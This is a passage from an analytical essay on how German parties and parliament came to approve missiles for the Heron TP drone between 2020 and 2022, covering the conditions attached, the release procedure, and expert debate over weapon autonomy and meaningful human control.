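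Scholz's ministry had already stopped the purchase when the SPD's members of the Bundestag voted. Their vote only confirmed a position that the party's co-leader had taken in public. The members who had sat through the expert hearings were outvoted.

The specialists also had a substantive objection, which the leadership did not emphasise. In July they had asked that crews use armed drones only where a mission's mandate expressly provided for it. On 9 December a speaker at a Forum DL21 evening checked the ministry's principles against the specialists' six conditions and found this one unmet, because the principles treated drones as just one of the capabilities a mandate covered. The SPD could have offered the CDU/CSU its consent in return for a stronger clause on mandates. Instead it asked for more debate in general, a condition that nobody could show they had met.

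### Supporters and opponents reply

People on both sides rejected Walter-Borjans's reason. Tobias Lindner, a Green opponent of the purchase, had told the SPD in the budget debate that the arguments had been exchanged and it had to pick a side. On the day the SPD group voted, the Greens submitted their own motion against armed drones, *Keine Beschaffung bewaffneter Drohnen für die Bundeswehr* (Keul, Bause and colleagues, 2020), which stated that both sides had been heard sufficiently. Claudia Major, a security expert at SWP, also disagreed with Walter-Borjans. André Wüstner, who headed the soldiers' association, pointed out that Germany had spent several years discussing "five, I stress, five armed drones".

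Mützenich defended the delay by telling AFP that almost only military people had a say, "but never doctors or Church representatives", and that he wanted an ethical debate about "automated killing" by the Bundeswehr. He was wrong about the churches, whose representatives had sat on the ministry's opening panel in May. The proposed drones would not have killed automatically either, since a crew would have fired every shot, in most cases only after an officer had approved it. His complaint that the formal events had heard too few outsiders was better founded.

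The fact that drone operators kill by joystick was also a poor reason to single out drones. Wolfgang Ischinger, who chaired the Munich Security Conference, replied that a fighter pilot can also kill by pressing a button 50 kilometres from a target he never sees.

Five days after the group's vote, the SPD held a digital "debate camp" with 70 speakers and 30 events to prepare its election manifesto. This was a good opportunity to discuss armed drones if the party's leaders mainly wanted debate. According to Internationale Politik Quarterly, the programme included feminist foreign policy but nothing on armed drones or defence in general.

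Critics therefore looked for other motives. Otte accused the SPD of courting left-wing voters before the 2021 election. Dempsey agreed, arguing that the party feared losing supporters to the Left and had started the same dispute before the 2013 election. The SPD stood at about 16 per cent in the polls, so the fear was plausible. But Internationale Politik Quarterly also described Mützenich and Walter-Borjans as simply pushing for policies they believed in. The party's left wing had taken the leading posts in 2019, and Mützenich had written his doctorate on nuclear-free zones.

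Conviction and electoral worry would both have led the SPD's leaders to refuse, so the refusal alone does not show which mattered more. But they postponed the decision instead of rejecting armed drones for good, which looks more like party management. A permanent refusal would have antagonised the defence specialists and perhaps Scholz, the party's candidate for chancellor, while approving the missiles would have antagonised the branches. The delay led only to Felgentreu's resignation and the loss of goodwill from a coalition partner that the SPD hoped to stop governing with.

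The SPD's treatment of the Eurodrone supports this reading. The party agreed to a 2021 budget with millions of euros for the aircraft, and in April 2021 the coalition approved the project without weapons. In February, The Left had warned in a Bundestag motion that the ministry planned to equip the Eurodrone with guided bombs. As with the Heron TP in 2018, the SPD could support an aircraft built to carry weapons and put off arming it.

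### The SPD's project group

In March 2021 the SPD executive assigned the postponed debate to a project group led by Herta Däubler-Gmelin. Six of its 13 members sat in the Bundestag, among them Möller and Gabriela Heinrich, who had signed the specialists' letter of July 2020. Nina Scheer, also a member, had argued in a paper that January that renouncing armed drones was an opportunity for peace policy. With its four outside experts, the group was more balanced than the peace groups' hearing.

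The group's five confidential sessions ran from 25 March to 12 October 2021, a schedule that suited a party facing an election. In May, a special party congress referred seven motions and amendments on armed drones to the group, so the delegates did not have to settle the question four months before the vote. The proposals included a demand from Stormarn, near Hamburg, for no armed drones at all and one from the SPD's London circle for comprehensive protection of soldiers. The group then paused for three months, met once more in September, and adopted its report 16 days after the election.

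The group had sorted its questions into six clusters. The published agendas list a speaker to introduce each cluster except the one on the automation of weapons. The June agenda skips an item number, so a presentation may be missing from the list. If not, the group gave no session time to the question of whether arming drones leads towards fully automated ones, although it named this as one of the critics' three main arguments.

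The critics' other two arguments were that the missiles would take money from more effective protection and that armed drones could turn local people against a mission. The SPD report gives three points in reply: the protection of soldiers, the gaps Germany needed to close to work with its allies, and a promise to keep the critics' objections in mind. The group never compared the cost of the missiles with that of other protective equipment or estimated how people living under the drones would react. It recommended that the SPD could consider arming drones to protect soldiers on missions abroad, subject to strict criteria. Two members dissented from the recommendation, but all supported the criteria.

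The group's six criteria covered the same points in the same order as the specialists' letter of July 2020. The group added details, such as a requirement to tell the Bundestag immediately when the general rules of engagement change. The executive had justified reconsidering the issue partly by citing the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya, where armies had used armed drones heavily as offensive weapons. But the recommendation still concerned the older case of German troops on missions abroad.

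The process gave the specialists' position a standing it had lacked in 2020. Three members of the Bundestag had conditionally supported armed drones in a private letter that year, but the party's branches and leaders had overruled them. After October 2021 the SPD's negotiators could point to a published report written partly by sceptics. Confidentiality probably made it easier for participants to compromise, but it also kept outsiders from seeing which arguments had persuaded them.

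### Four votes at the Greens' congress

The Greens had further to move. Their party congresses in 2012 and 2016 had rejected armed drones, drones that could carry weapons, and the development of such aircraft, according to an amendment the party published. In a Bundestag motion of December 2020, the Greens said that none of the Bundeswehr's eleven armed missions at the time had a use for armed drones. In Mali, for example, the Bundeswehr flew reconnaissance for UN peacekeepers, and the UN was very critical of armed drones.

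The motion also reported that the government had replied to a written question about support from allied armed drones for the Bundeswehr in Afghanistan by saying it knew of none. Yet soldiers had told the parliamentary commissioner years earlier that many of their operations had depended on such support. Either the government had kept no usable record of it or nobody had searched thoroughly, so the supporters of armed drones lacked their best evidence while the Greens and the SPD were deciding their positions.

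Six months later, from 11 to 13 June 2021, the Greens held a digital congress to adopt their election manifesto. Katja Keul, who had led the December motion, proposed a sentence calling the arming of drones wrong. *Kapitel 6* (Jende, 2021), a proposed amendment, would have allowed armed drones only where troops or innocent civilians were in danger. The delegates adopted a middle version that condemned illegal killings by drone but acknowledged that the systems can protect soldiers better in certain situations. It also required the scenarios for their use to be clear before any decision to buy them.

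The middle version passed by four votes. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2021), which opposed any opening towards armed drones, the former environment minister Jürgen Trittin proposed it. Trittin was one of the two leaders named on the Greens' April 2013 motion against buying armed drones, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, and he also signed the motion of December 2020.

Keul had spoken for the parliamentary group against the change. In *Meine Rede zu der Bewaffnung von Drohnen* (Keul, 2021), she attacked the compromise itself. She argued that demanding scenarios first was pointless because they had long been available and the parties had discussed them thoroughly. She added that naming scenarios would bind nobody once a coalition agreement had expired.

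She was right that the condition was weak. It required an explanation that the ministry had already given twice, with its examples of the camp and the convoy, and it did not specify what would count as a good enough answer. But it was useful because a manifesto that ruled out the missiles would have made coalition talks with the CDU/CSU harder. The CDU/CSU wanted the missiles, and observers widely expected the Greens to govern with it. The evidence doesn't show how many delegates had this in mind. If three of them had switched their votes from for to against, the party would have entered the coalition talks without the text.

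### The coalition agreement of November 2021

After the election, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP negotiated a coalition government. On 24 November they announced that they would allow drones to be armed during the parliamentary term, under conditions still to be decided. Overt Defense's *German Coalition Deal Greenlights Armed Drones, Tornado Replacement* (2021) translates their agreement as saying that armed drones "can contribute to the protection of soldiers in missions abroad".

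The coalition agreement gave the FDP the weapons it had wanted for years. The SPD's project group had supported a conditional yes six weeks before the negotiations. The Greens gave up the most, because their manifesto required scenarios for using armed drones before a decision, while the agreement made the decision and named one general purpose. Greve (2022) complained in *Aufrüstungsspirale beenden*, a motion with 72 co-signatories for the Greens' January 2022 congress, that the agreement went far beyond the party's position. The motion called on the Greens in government to buy no armed drones that term and suggested a special congress on the issue.

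The military argument for arming drones had weakened by then. NATO had left Afghanistan in the summer, ending the Bundeswehr mission from which supporters drew most of their examples. In August, as Greve noted, an American drone had killed several civilians in Kabul, including children. Both events should have made the parties more cautious if they had been weighing the evidence afresh. The main changes in favour of the missiles since December 2020 were the party positions and the need for a joint programme.

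On 5 December 2021, a congress of the Berlin SPD considered a motion, *Für eine verantwortungsvolle Rüstungspolitik* (SPD Berlin 2021), that would accept armed drones only under strict criteria and called for research into whether operating them lowers soldiers' inhibitions. The branch referred the motion to the federal party's 2023 congress. Six days later, at the federal SPD congress, the party's youth wing made the executive take up the question again. According to press reports collected in Rassbach's *Presseberichte über die Debatte über Bewaffnung von Drohnen auf dem Bundesparteitag* (2021), Sebastian Roloff, a Bavarian member of the Bundestag, regarded the matter as completely open.

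### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the two committees approved the missiles on 6 April. The defence ministry told members in a paper, quoted by AFP, that the attack had changed the security situation in Europe and that the Bundeswehr had to upgrade its equipment "without delay", including the drones.

The ministry now cited a war against a state with modern air defences to justify a weapon that the coalition had approved four months earlier for missions abroad. This was a weak argument for the Heron TP, which flies at no more than 400 kilometres an hour. In December 2020 Anja Dahlmann of SWP had told DW that Germany did not need combat drones for national defence, because slow ones would not last long in contested airspace. The missiles would also take up to two years to arrive.

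The invasion therefore cannot explain why the SPD, the Greens and the FDP agreed to armed drones, but it can explain why opponents within the SPD and the Greens did not slow the purchase. In December and January, they were still demanding that their parties reopen the question. After Scholz announced 100 billion euros for the Bundeswehr, a dispute over a contract for 152.6 million euros would have been hard to sustain. Without the war, the opponents might have won a delay or tougher terms, but the coalition would probably still have bought the missiles, later and after more argument. Internationale Politik Quarterly had described a reversal after the election as possible as early as March 2021.

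Coalition bargaining explains more of the result than the war does. The SPD's veto blocked a purchase that most members of the Bundestag favoured, and a new coalition with the FDP later made the purchase part of its programme. The elections that produced these coalitions were hardly about drones.

Argument had a smaller but visible effect. The Greens accepted that armed drones can protect soldiers, which their parliamentary group had disputed six months before. In July 2020, before the public hearing, the SPD's list of conditions addressed the critics' fears of illegal killings, remote decisions and automation, and it continued to do so through the project group. The FDP had moved to arm the drones quickly without asking for such conditions, so the missiles would probably have come with fewer conditions if the critics had stayed silent.

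## The 2022 approval and its conditions

The conditions applied to a fairly small purchase. On 6 April 2022, the governing parties approved 152.6 million euros for 140 missiles, or about 1.1 million each. According to Shephard Media, the total also covers training and maintenance, so the missiles alone cost less. Sixty of the missiles are meant for training, which would leave 16 for operations on each of the five aircraft. That is enough to protect patrols for some time but not for a long campaign of strikes.

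### Which committee decided

News reports from that day differ on which committee made the decision. AFP and Shephard Media credited the defence committee. The Bundeswehr, in a statement quoted by Jennings, named the budget committee, as did Frei. Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022) mentioned both.

Both committees voted, but with different powers. The defence committee met at nine in the morning. Its agenda, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2022), is dated 31 March and lists 17 items, including the Eurodrone's costs and the possible purchase of the Israeli air defence system Arrow 3. It doesn't list missiles for the Heron TP, so the missiles were probably added late. The budget committee met at two in the afternoon, and its chairman had put the missiles on the agenda only the day before, in the Bundestag's *2. Ergänzungsmitteilung* (2022).

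That notice announces, without mentioning drones, a defence contract worth more than 25 million euros. The contract is described in a finance ministry paper marked for official use only. The notice also refers to two papers that the committee had adopted in the previous parliament. The defence ministry's 2020 report gives the same two document numbers for the Heron TP lease and its spending condition, so the contract must be the one for the missiles.

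Under the 25-million-euro rule, a contract of this size needed the budget committee's approval. The defence committee also discusses such proposals, but it only advises. AFP's parliamentary sources were therefore describing the advice the defence committee gave in the morning, and the Bundeswehr was describing the decision the budget committee made in the afternoon.

### Whether the full Bundestag ever voted

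The full chamber never held a separate vote on buying the missiles. Shephard Media reported that it had rejected at least one FDP motion for armed drones. Under the same agenda item, the budget committee also had to consent to spending beyond the budgeted amounts. Parliament had not yet passed the 2022 budget and the government was still working under the previous year's budget law, so the chamber had not set aside all of this money in advance.

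The full Bundestag came closest to voting on armed drones in June 2022, when it created the 100-billion-euro special fund for the Bundeswehr. The fund's spending plan, *Wirtschaftsplan Sondervermoegen* (2022), lists "Bewaffnung HERON TP" (arming the Heron TP) among the air projects, alongside F-35 fighter jets and heavy transport helicopters. It allowed the government to sign contracts worth 33.4 billion euros in later years for these projects together. The drone's missiles made up less than half a per cent of that sum, and the budget committee had already approved them two months earlier. Members who wanted to vote against the missiles had to vote against the whole fund.

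In 2018 the coalition had promised that "the Bundestag" would decide separately on weapons. The parties probably meant a committee vote, since both the defence ministry and the SPD later described the 2018 spending condition as a resolution of the Bundestag, although the budget committee had passed it. A committee vote was legally sufficient, but after ten years of argument over whether the country had debated armed drones enough, most of the chamber's 736 members never had to vote on whether to approve them.

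### Four texts, seven conditions

The conditions appear in four texts: the defence ministry's 15 principles of July 2020, the SPD project group's criteria of October 2021, the coalition agreement of November 2021, and the spending condition that the budget committee adopted when it approved the missiles. The last column of the table follows the draft of the committee's resolution, which Bloomberg and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung obtained before the vote.

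| Condition | 2020 principles | SPD criteria, 2021 | Coalition agreement, 2021 | Committee resolution, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on extrajudicial killing | Not named; crews may attack only lawful military targets in an armed conflict, and otherwise use force as a rule only against imminent danger to life | Explicit ban | The parties reject such killings, also by drone | Ban in principle |
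| Explicit mandate for each mission | Prior Bundestag approval, as for any deployment | Yes, and the mandate must repeat the conditions | Not specified | Parliament must approve combat use "explicitly" |
| Crew in the area of operations | Yes, as part of the definition of an armed drone | Yes, and so must those who decide and control | Not specified | Yes |
| Human decision to fire | An officer approves, except in self-defence | Only humans may decide; no fully automated drones | The parties reject weapons wholly outside human control | No separate rule reported |
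| Published rules | The principles are public, the rules of engagement are not | The government must publish a binding concept for use | "Binding and transparent conditions" | The government must draft binding principles |
| Reporting to parliament | None | Immediate notice if the general rules of engagement change | Not specified | The defence and foreign affairs committees must approve the principles |
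| Damage assessment | From the air after every strike; on the ground if there are signs of civilian victims | None, but the effects on civilians count, including care for them | Not specified | None reported |

The coalition took part of its resolution from the ministry's third principle of 2020, which has practically the same wording. In Overt Defense's translation of the draft, this sentence limits the use of armed drones by international and constitutional law and by the mission, area and capabilities that the Bundestag has approved. The most important addition was the word "explicitly", which met the SPD specialists' old demand for an express mandate. Giving two committees a vote on the principles was also new, since the ministry had written the 2020 version alone.

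The draft also calls the protection of soldiers a guiding principle, which is weaker than a limit. A crew that attacked a weapons store far from any German patrol would go against the spirit of the resolution, but the store could still be a lawful target under the ministry's principles.

The ministry's pledge against extrajudicial killing appears in the body of its report, but the 15 principles do not use the term. The omission makes little practical difference, because a ban on killing outside the law repeats what the law already requires. Such a ban could not settle a case like Dickow's fleeing convoy, where the dispute is over whom the law allows a crew to attack.

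The rule on where the crew sits is loosely worded. The BMVg wrote in the summary of its report that crews are as a rule stationed near the area of operations, and in the principles that the pilot is in it. "Near" could mean a neighbouring country. The principles also make the pilot's location part of the definition of an armed drone, not a duty, so read literally they would not cover a missile-carrying drone flown from Germany. The ministry told a citizen who asked in 2020 that it had no such plan. The SPD still closed the gap by requiring the people who decide, and the units that control the aircraft, to be in the area the Bundestag had approved, on the grounds that only there could they judge the danger to soldiers and civilians realistically.

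### One strike through the release procedure

The ministry described its weapon-release procedure in general terms. Suppose a German patrol is on a multinational mission in a country at war, with an armed Heron TP overhead.

1. **Detection:** The drone's camera shows four men setting up a mortar behind a farmhouse, two kilometres from the patrol. The crew watches from a ground station in the area of operations, and a radio and video link connects it to the patrol's commander.
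2. **Report:** The crew reports the mortar to a command post, where an officer sees the same pictures.
3. **Legal check:** The officer, usually a major or above, goes through the rules of engagement with a legal adviser. Do the men show hostile intent? Can he clearly identify them as enemy forces? Is anyone in the farmhouse, and would the harm to them be excessive compared with the military advantage? The more likely civilian harm is, the higher the rank of the officer who has to decide.
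4. **Veto:** Each nation taking part can have a "red card holder" in the process, who can stop the strike at once if it would break that nation's own restrictions. The German one could do so if the mortar stood outside the area in the Bundestag's mandate.
5. **Order:** If nobody objects, the crew receives an order that defines the target.
6. **Firing:** The patrol's commander normally calls for the shot. The crew checks the aim point through the missile's own sensor and can still break off the attack if somebody walks out of the farmhouse.
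7. **Assessment:** The drone stays overhead and films the damage. If there are signs of civilian victims, the principles require an inspection on the ground as soon as it is safe enough.

Throughout a mission, the drone sends its sensor data to the Bundeswehr's operations command in Germany, and the ground station and the image analysts each keep a recording. The ministry called this an "open cockpit" and argued that it reduces the risk of misjudgement. This is plausible, because a drone crew can consult a lawyer about a target, while a jet pilot with seconds to find one cannot.

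The ministry added that the procedure was largely the same as for Germany's Tornado jets in the campaign against Islamic State, and that many members of the Bundestag had seen it on visits to the bases. But those jets flew reconnaissance, so the visitors cannot have watched a German crew receive permission to fire.

The fewest safeguards apply in the situation supporters cared about most. If the mortar is already firing at the patrol, a strike is self-defence, and the principles no longer require an officer's approval. The patrol's commander and the drone crew could then agree on the strike between themselves. A human still decides, and soldiers could die if the strike were delayed, so the exception is reasonable. But it could cover both of the ministry's own examples, the camp and the convoy, so the full procedure would apply mainly to less urgent strikes.

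### How firmly the conditions bind

The four texts have little legal force of their own. The ministry can rewrite its principles, the SPD's criteria bound nobody outside the party, and the coalition agreement and the spending condition are mainly political commitments. The strength of each condition therefore depends on any law or order that backs it.

| Condition | Who must comply | Who checks | What happens on a breach | Can a later majority drop it? |
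|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on extrajudicial killing | Soldiers, commanders and the government | Superiors, then public prosecutors | Disciplinary and criminal proceedings | The pledge, yes; the laws on killing and war crimes would remain |
| Explicit mandate | The government | The Bundestag and the Federal Constitutional Court | The Bundestag can end the mission or go to court | The need for a mandate, no, because it follows from the Basic Law; the need to name armed drones, yes |
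| Crew in the area | The ministry | The defence and budget committees | No penalty; the budget committee can refuse later contracts | Yes |
| Human decision to fire | Crews and officers | Superiors and legal advisers | Disciplinary proceedings, and criminal ones if the killing was unlawful | The ministry could change its principle without a vote |
| Published rules | The ministry | The two committees that approve them | No penalty; political pressure | Yes |
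| Reporting to parliament | The government | Committees, and any group through written questions | Political pressure; a court case if the government breaks a statutory duty | The extra reports, yes; the statutory duty, only by passing a new law |
| Damage assessment | Crews and commanders | Their superiors | Disciplinary proceedings if an order required it | The ministry could change its principle without a vote |

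The ministry's principle on breaches provides for disciplinary action for violating rules of engagement and orders, but does not mention violations of the principles. Commanders are to turn the principles into such rules for each mission "where possible". A soldier can therefore be punished for ignoring a principle only after someone has written it into an order. The rules of engagement that would contain most of the principles are classified.

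A committee resolution can last for years, but it is easy to end. The ministry obeyed the 2018 condition for almost four years, and the condition was still on the committee's agenda in April 2022, after an election and a change of government. One committee majority was then enough to clear the way for the missiles, in a vote the 2018 text had provided for. A later majority can remove the 2022 conditions in the same way, whether or not they provide for such a vote.

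The SPD's project group had proposed a stronger mechanism, in which every mandate would contain the conditions as well as permission for armed drones. The full chamber would then have voted on the conditions each time, and a government that ignored them would have exceeded its mandate, a matter for the Constitutional Court. The group also wanted the party to examine whether to develop the Parliamentary Participation Act further. A rule in the Act would have stayed in force until the chamber passed another law. On this point, the reported 2022 draft calls only for explicit approval.

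How parliament gives this approval also matters, because a separate vote on the drones would let members send the troops without the missiles, but a single vote on the whole mandate does not.

Frei predicted that the conditions would make it impossible to use the drones when soldiers needed them, which he called a possible danger to life and limb. The reported terms do not support this, because parliament would decide before a mission whether armed drones may be sent, and no member would take part in decisions about individual shots. His objection is stronger for a mission that begins peacefully with unarmed drones and then turns violent. The government would then need a new mandate to use the missiles, although the law allows it to act first in an emergency. Frei's party returned to government in May 2025, again with the SPD, which gave critics of the conditions a chance to change them.

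### The weapons review and what stays secret

Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This safeguard does not depend on a majority in the German parliament. Reviewers check, for example, whether the weapon can be aimed at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Under the ministry's sixth principle, commanders must take the findings into account when they choose a weapon for the drone.

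A guided missile with a small warhead should easily pass the Article 36 review. The review covers the weapon and its expected use, so it cannot show whether a particular strike is lawful. The ministry also conducts the review itself, on a weapon it wants to buy. Article 36 does not require states to publish the result, and none of the four texts requires the ministry to show it to parliament.

Outsiders could not do the review themselves because Israel has classified the missile's details. Bloomberg named the seller as Rafael, an Israeli state-owned arms company, but knowing the seller is not enough to work out how far from a house the missile can be used safely.

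The rules of engagement are secret too, although each soldier carries a pocket-sized summary. The government could probably publish more of them without much risk, particularly the rules on who may approve a strike, which the ministry had already described in public. Secrecy is easier to justify for the rules on when a crew may fire, because an enemy could exploit them.

The recordings are the most useful evidence, but the rules provide least for outside access to them. The Bundeswehr would store film of every strike in several places, along with an assessment of the damage. Yet the published principles and the reported draft do not oblige the ministry to tell parliament that a strike has killed civilians. The SPD's criteria required immediate notice of changes to the general rules, but not of deaths. The Parliamentary Participation Act obliges the government to inform the Bundestag regularly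 about its missions, and the defence committee's agenda for 6 April began, after announcements, with a report on the areas of operations. A minister could mention a strike in such a report, but the meetings are normally closed, and members would learn what the ministry chose to include.

### The Eurodrone resolution

On 19 May 2022, six weeks after approving the missiles, the budget committee passed a spending condition on the next aircraft, the Eurodrone. The federal government wrote that December that it was to be armed on the basis of this resolution. In 2018 the committee had used a spending condition to keep weapons off a drone. The coalition agreement had prepared for arming the Eurodrone by referring to armed drones in general, not only the Heron TP.

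The resolution concerned 21 aircraft, compared with five in the April vote. The government also planned to extend the Heron TP lease until the Eurodrone could take over in 2032, and was prepared to consider buying the leased aircraft outright. The missiles approved in April could therefore be in use for about eight years instead of three.

The April conditions fit the Eurodrone less well. The coalition wrote them for soldiers on missions abroad, but the government also plans to use the Eurodrone to defend Germany and its allies. If Germany were attacked, no mandate would list the drone among the approved capabilities, and stationing the crew in the area of operations would mean little more than keeping the crew in Germany.

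The government planned to submit the contract for the Eurodrone's missiles in 2027 or 2028. The budget committee will then vote on a price again and can attach the 2022 conditions, stricter ones or none.

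## How the debate dealt with autonomy

The reported draft of the April 2022 resolution did not separately require a human to decide on each shot. The budget committee could assume a human would decide in the case of the Heron TP, because its weapons fire only when the crew fires them. But critics had argued from the start that Germany would move from remotely piloted drones to weapons that pick their own targets.

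In October 2012 the SPD asked the government whether the planned drones could engage targets autonomously, and it never got a direct answer. Two months later the institute SWP published a plea by Marcel Dickow and Hilmar Linnenkamp against "flying automata". The 2013 coalition agreement promised to examine new weapon systems and to seek an international ban on fully automated weapons that take the decision to fire away from people. In practice this left diplomats to deal with autonomous weapons, and the defence ministry and the Bundestag to deal with armed drones.

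### Two warnings in June 2014

In his statement for the 2014 hearing, Dickow began with the radio link. An operator on the ground is safe but depends on a connection that an enemy can jam or falsify and that can lag by several seconds, especially via satellite. Manufacturers were therefore moving functions onto the aircraft. They were already testing or researching automatic take-off and landing, refuelling in the air and flight in swarms. He expected software to manage parts of the mission next, such as working out the best orbit for watching several targets at once.

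He saw other pressures toward autonomy. A drone that transmits less is harder for an enemy to detect. Sensors also collect more data than a satellite link can carry, so an onboard computer has to process it first.

Dickow then described how software assists the operators on the ground. It evaluates the video, identifies and ranks people and objects, tracks them across several sensors and merges everything into one picture. The operator cannot follow in real time how it arrives at its suggestions or which options it has already discarded. Suppose forty vehicles leave a town after an attack and the software marks three as suspicious. The operator can study those three and approve or refuse a strike, but he will probably not look at the other thirty-seven, and he does not know why the software did not mark them. He confirms every shot, but the software made much of the selection before he saw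 anything.

Dickow regarded such software as at least partly autonomous, regardless of who gives the final order. He thought no definition could keep it out of weapons, because armies were already using it and civilian industries such as carmaking would develop it further anyway. He expected allies to press the Bundeswehr to keep its equipment compatible with theirs. He concluded that Germany could credibly resist only by refusing to arm systems that were already becoming more autonomous.

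Schörnig argued that the next generation of aircraft would push air forces toward autonomy. The drones of 2014 could follow programmed waypoints and land automatically, but people gave the order to fire. An aircraft designed without a cockpit can turn more sharply and avoid radar better, which is useful in air combat and in attacks on air defences. Decisions there may have to be made within a fraction of a second, but a control signal takes one to two seconds. An air force that wants to use such an aircraft fully has to let the computer make such decisions. Schörnig therefore distrusted promises to keep a human "in the loop", approving each attack, or "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene. He called armed drones the first step onto a slope that leads almost inevitably to lethal autonomous weapons unless politicians act to prevent it.

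Dickow wanted Germany to stop before the first step, while Schörnig believed that states could still agree on limits because none of them yet had fully autonomous lethal weapons. Schörnig wanted Germany to work for a ban on these weapons and for restrictions on remotely piloted drones, whether or not it bought armed drones itself.

Dickow's argument fits the Heron TP better than Schörnig's. Schörnig admitted that speed and stealth are practically irrelevant when a drone supports soldiers on the ground, so the pressure he described hardly applies to a slow aircraft circling over a convoy. Software that sorts the pictures is useful on slow drones too.

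### An engineer's answer

Wolfgang Koch of the Fraunhofer institute FKIE, which does research for the Bundeswehr, gave the fullest reply that September in epd-Dokumentation. He left out "combat robots" that search for their own targets, arguing that all the Bundeswehr's longer-term planning documents made people responsible for every use of weapons. He wrote that developing such robots was not a topic in Germany, and that he saw no reason to suspect an army under parliamentary control of a hidden agenda.

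Koch also compared drones with weapons that armies already had. Fire-and-forget missiles have long steered themselves to the target with their own sensors, while the crew of an armed drone can watch the target until the missile hits. He thought it fair to ask whether weapons that people control to the end should replace those they release and forget. This is a strong point, because a crew that can still call off a missile has more control than people have over many weapons that nobody was debating.

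Koch confirmed Dickow's facts, however. His field, sensor data fusion, exists because people cannot take in so much data in the time available. The software finds, follows and classifies objects and looks for anomalies. Koch responded to the problem of filtering by saying that a good picture also shows what remains uncertain or unexplained. Software that displayed how uncertain its assessment of the others was would help the officer with the three marked vehicles. The ministry could have required such a display, but none of its 15 principles of 2020 deals with software.

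Koch made one exception, for a frigate shooting down approaching missiles. People are too slow to take part directly in each of these decisions, and he considered the case different because the ship only reacts to an attack that threatens everyone on board. The exception is sensible, but it accepts that a weapon may fire without human approval if time is short enough, and the need for speed is also the main argument for autonomy in other weapons.

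### How autonomy left the agenda in 2020

By 2020 the BMVg's standard answer was to define its drones as aircraft that licensed military pilots fly and that are "hence not autonomous", and to add that the government rejected lethal autonomous weapons. The definition was accurate, but it did not answer the critics, who had not claimed that the Heron TP was autonomous and were asking what would come after it.

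The ministry did record that question in its chapter on ethics and replied that people would always decide. It also promised that chapter 6 would deal in particular with the ethical question of autonomy. Chapter 6 covers mandates, the chain of command, care for drone crews and the rules of engagement, but not autonomy. The ministry may have meant its description of the release procedure as the answer, since people decide at every stage. But the description leaves out the software that prepares what those people see.

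The federal government followed the same pattern that month in a reply to the Left Party, rejecting the word "Kampfdrohne" (combat drone) because people regularly equate it with lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry had declined to invite former American drone pilots who, according to the Left, were also warning that drone warfare was becoming increasingly automated, so their absence kept that subject out of the discussion as well.

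The defence committee drew the same boundary for its October hearing, whose title named only remotely piloted aircraft. Marxsen began his statement by setting aside the legal aspects of automatic weapons because they were not part of the discussion. But his main concern was that nobody could properly check afterwards whether a strike had been legal, and this becomes even harder if software has helped to choose the target.

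The committee had reason to keep the hearing narrow, since it had to decide about five aircraft and a debate about every future weapon might never have ended. Someone still had to take up the wider question elsewhere. The SPD could have insisted on this, but it asked for little. One of its conditions was a categorical rejection of fully automated drones. FIfF, an association of computer scientists for peace, pointed out in 2020 that the coalition agreement already contained this rejection. The CDU and CSU could therefore accept the condition without giving anything up.

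Dahlmann, who led an international panel on regulating autonomous weapons, treated armed drones and autonomy as separate questions. She had little objection to arming the Heron TP, and she expected neither the next German drone nor the one after that to be fully autonomous. But she considered the gradual loss of human control over the use of force unacceptable on legal and ethical grounds, and she feared that faster weapons would make conflicts escalate more easily.

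Unlike Dickow, Dahlmann did not think that everything depended on refusing the missiles. She thought Germany could use its experience with the Heron TP to regulate later weapons, provided that parliament dealt with them. The Bundestag had not yet done so, and had never passed a resolution on autonomous weapons. The foreign office and the defence ministry set the German position together, and apart from statements and working papers for international talks there was no binding public document. She proposed that the Bundestag adopt guidelines and that the defence ministry write a strategy based on them.

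### Parliament's own report

The Bundestag did have research on autonomous weapons, but a different committee had ordered it. In 2017 the committee for research and technology assessment commissioned a report from TAB, parliament's office for technology assessment. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020) appeared on 21 October, sixteen days after the defence committee's hearing. Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl had largely finished it by the end of 2018, and the research committee dated its preface six days before the hearing. The ethicist Bernhard Koch co-wrote one of the three expert opinions behind the report. The defence committee's 2014 panel had included no ethicist.

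Grünwald and Kehl found no sharp line between automatic, automated and autonomous weapons. How a weapon is classified depends partly on its technology, but also on how complicated its surroundings are and how well people and machine work together. They considered the phrase "human in the loop" far too crude to settle who is responsible for an attack. Dickow had told the defence committee much the same six years earlier.

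They also described a stricter standard that many campaign groups and some states prefer, called meaningful human control. It has three requirements:

- The operator has adequate information about the purpose, the context and the effects of the attack.
- A person starts the attack by an active step.
- The people who plan and carry out the attack can be held to account.

Dickow worries about the first requirement. The officer with the three marked vehicles presses the button himself and can be punished for a crime, but he may not know enough about what the software left out.

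The authors doubted that software could soon distinguish lawful targets from protected people well enough to comply with the law. That requires recognising objects reliably and also judging people's behaviour and intentions. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still. They thought software could most easily meet the duty of precaution, which requires an attacker to choose the least harmful means.

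Germany's options included pressing for rules in the UN, building a coalition of willing states as in the campaign against landmines, and renouncing autonomous weapons on its own in a binding and verifiable way. Dahlmann had hoped the report would be a starting point for parliament, but the SPD's project group, for one, apparently paid little attention to the automation of weapons the following year.

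### The group on the FCAS combat aircraft

Schörnig's argument applies most directly to the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France, Germany and Spain planned as a replacement for the Rafale and Eurofighter jets by 2040. The 2020 plan consisted of a new manned fighter, accompanying drones and a network for exchanging data between them. The fighter would have to survive in airspace that an enemy defends, where radio links are least reliable and there is the least time to react.

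Airbus, one of the main developers, and Koch's institute FKIE had set up a working group on responsible technology to accompany the German side of the project. Dahlmann was a member but wrote that an industry-led panel was not enough and that parliament had to examine the project itself. She was right about the group's limits. It can tell engineers what the law requires while design changes are still cheap, but Airbus wants to build the aircraft, and only the budget committee can withhold the money.

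### The three classes of December 2022

The government set out its terms most clearly on 1 December 2022, when the AfD asked whether the Bundeswehr would get autonomous or partly autonomous lethal weapons. The Bundesregierung distinguished three classes:

- **Fully autonomous weapons** are completely beyond human power and are not subject to any framework of human control.
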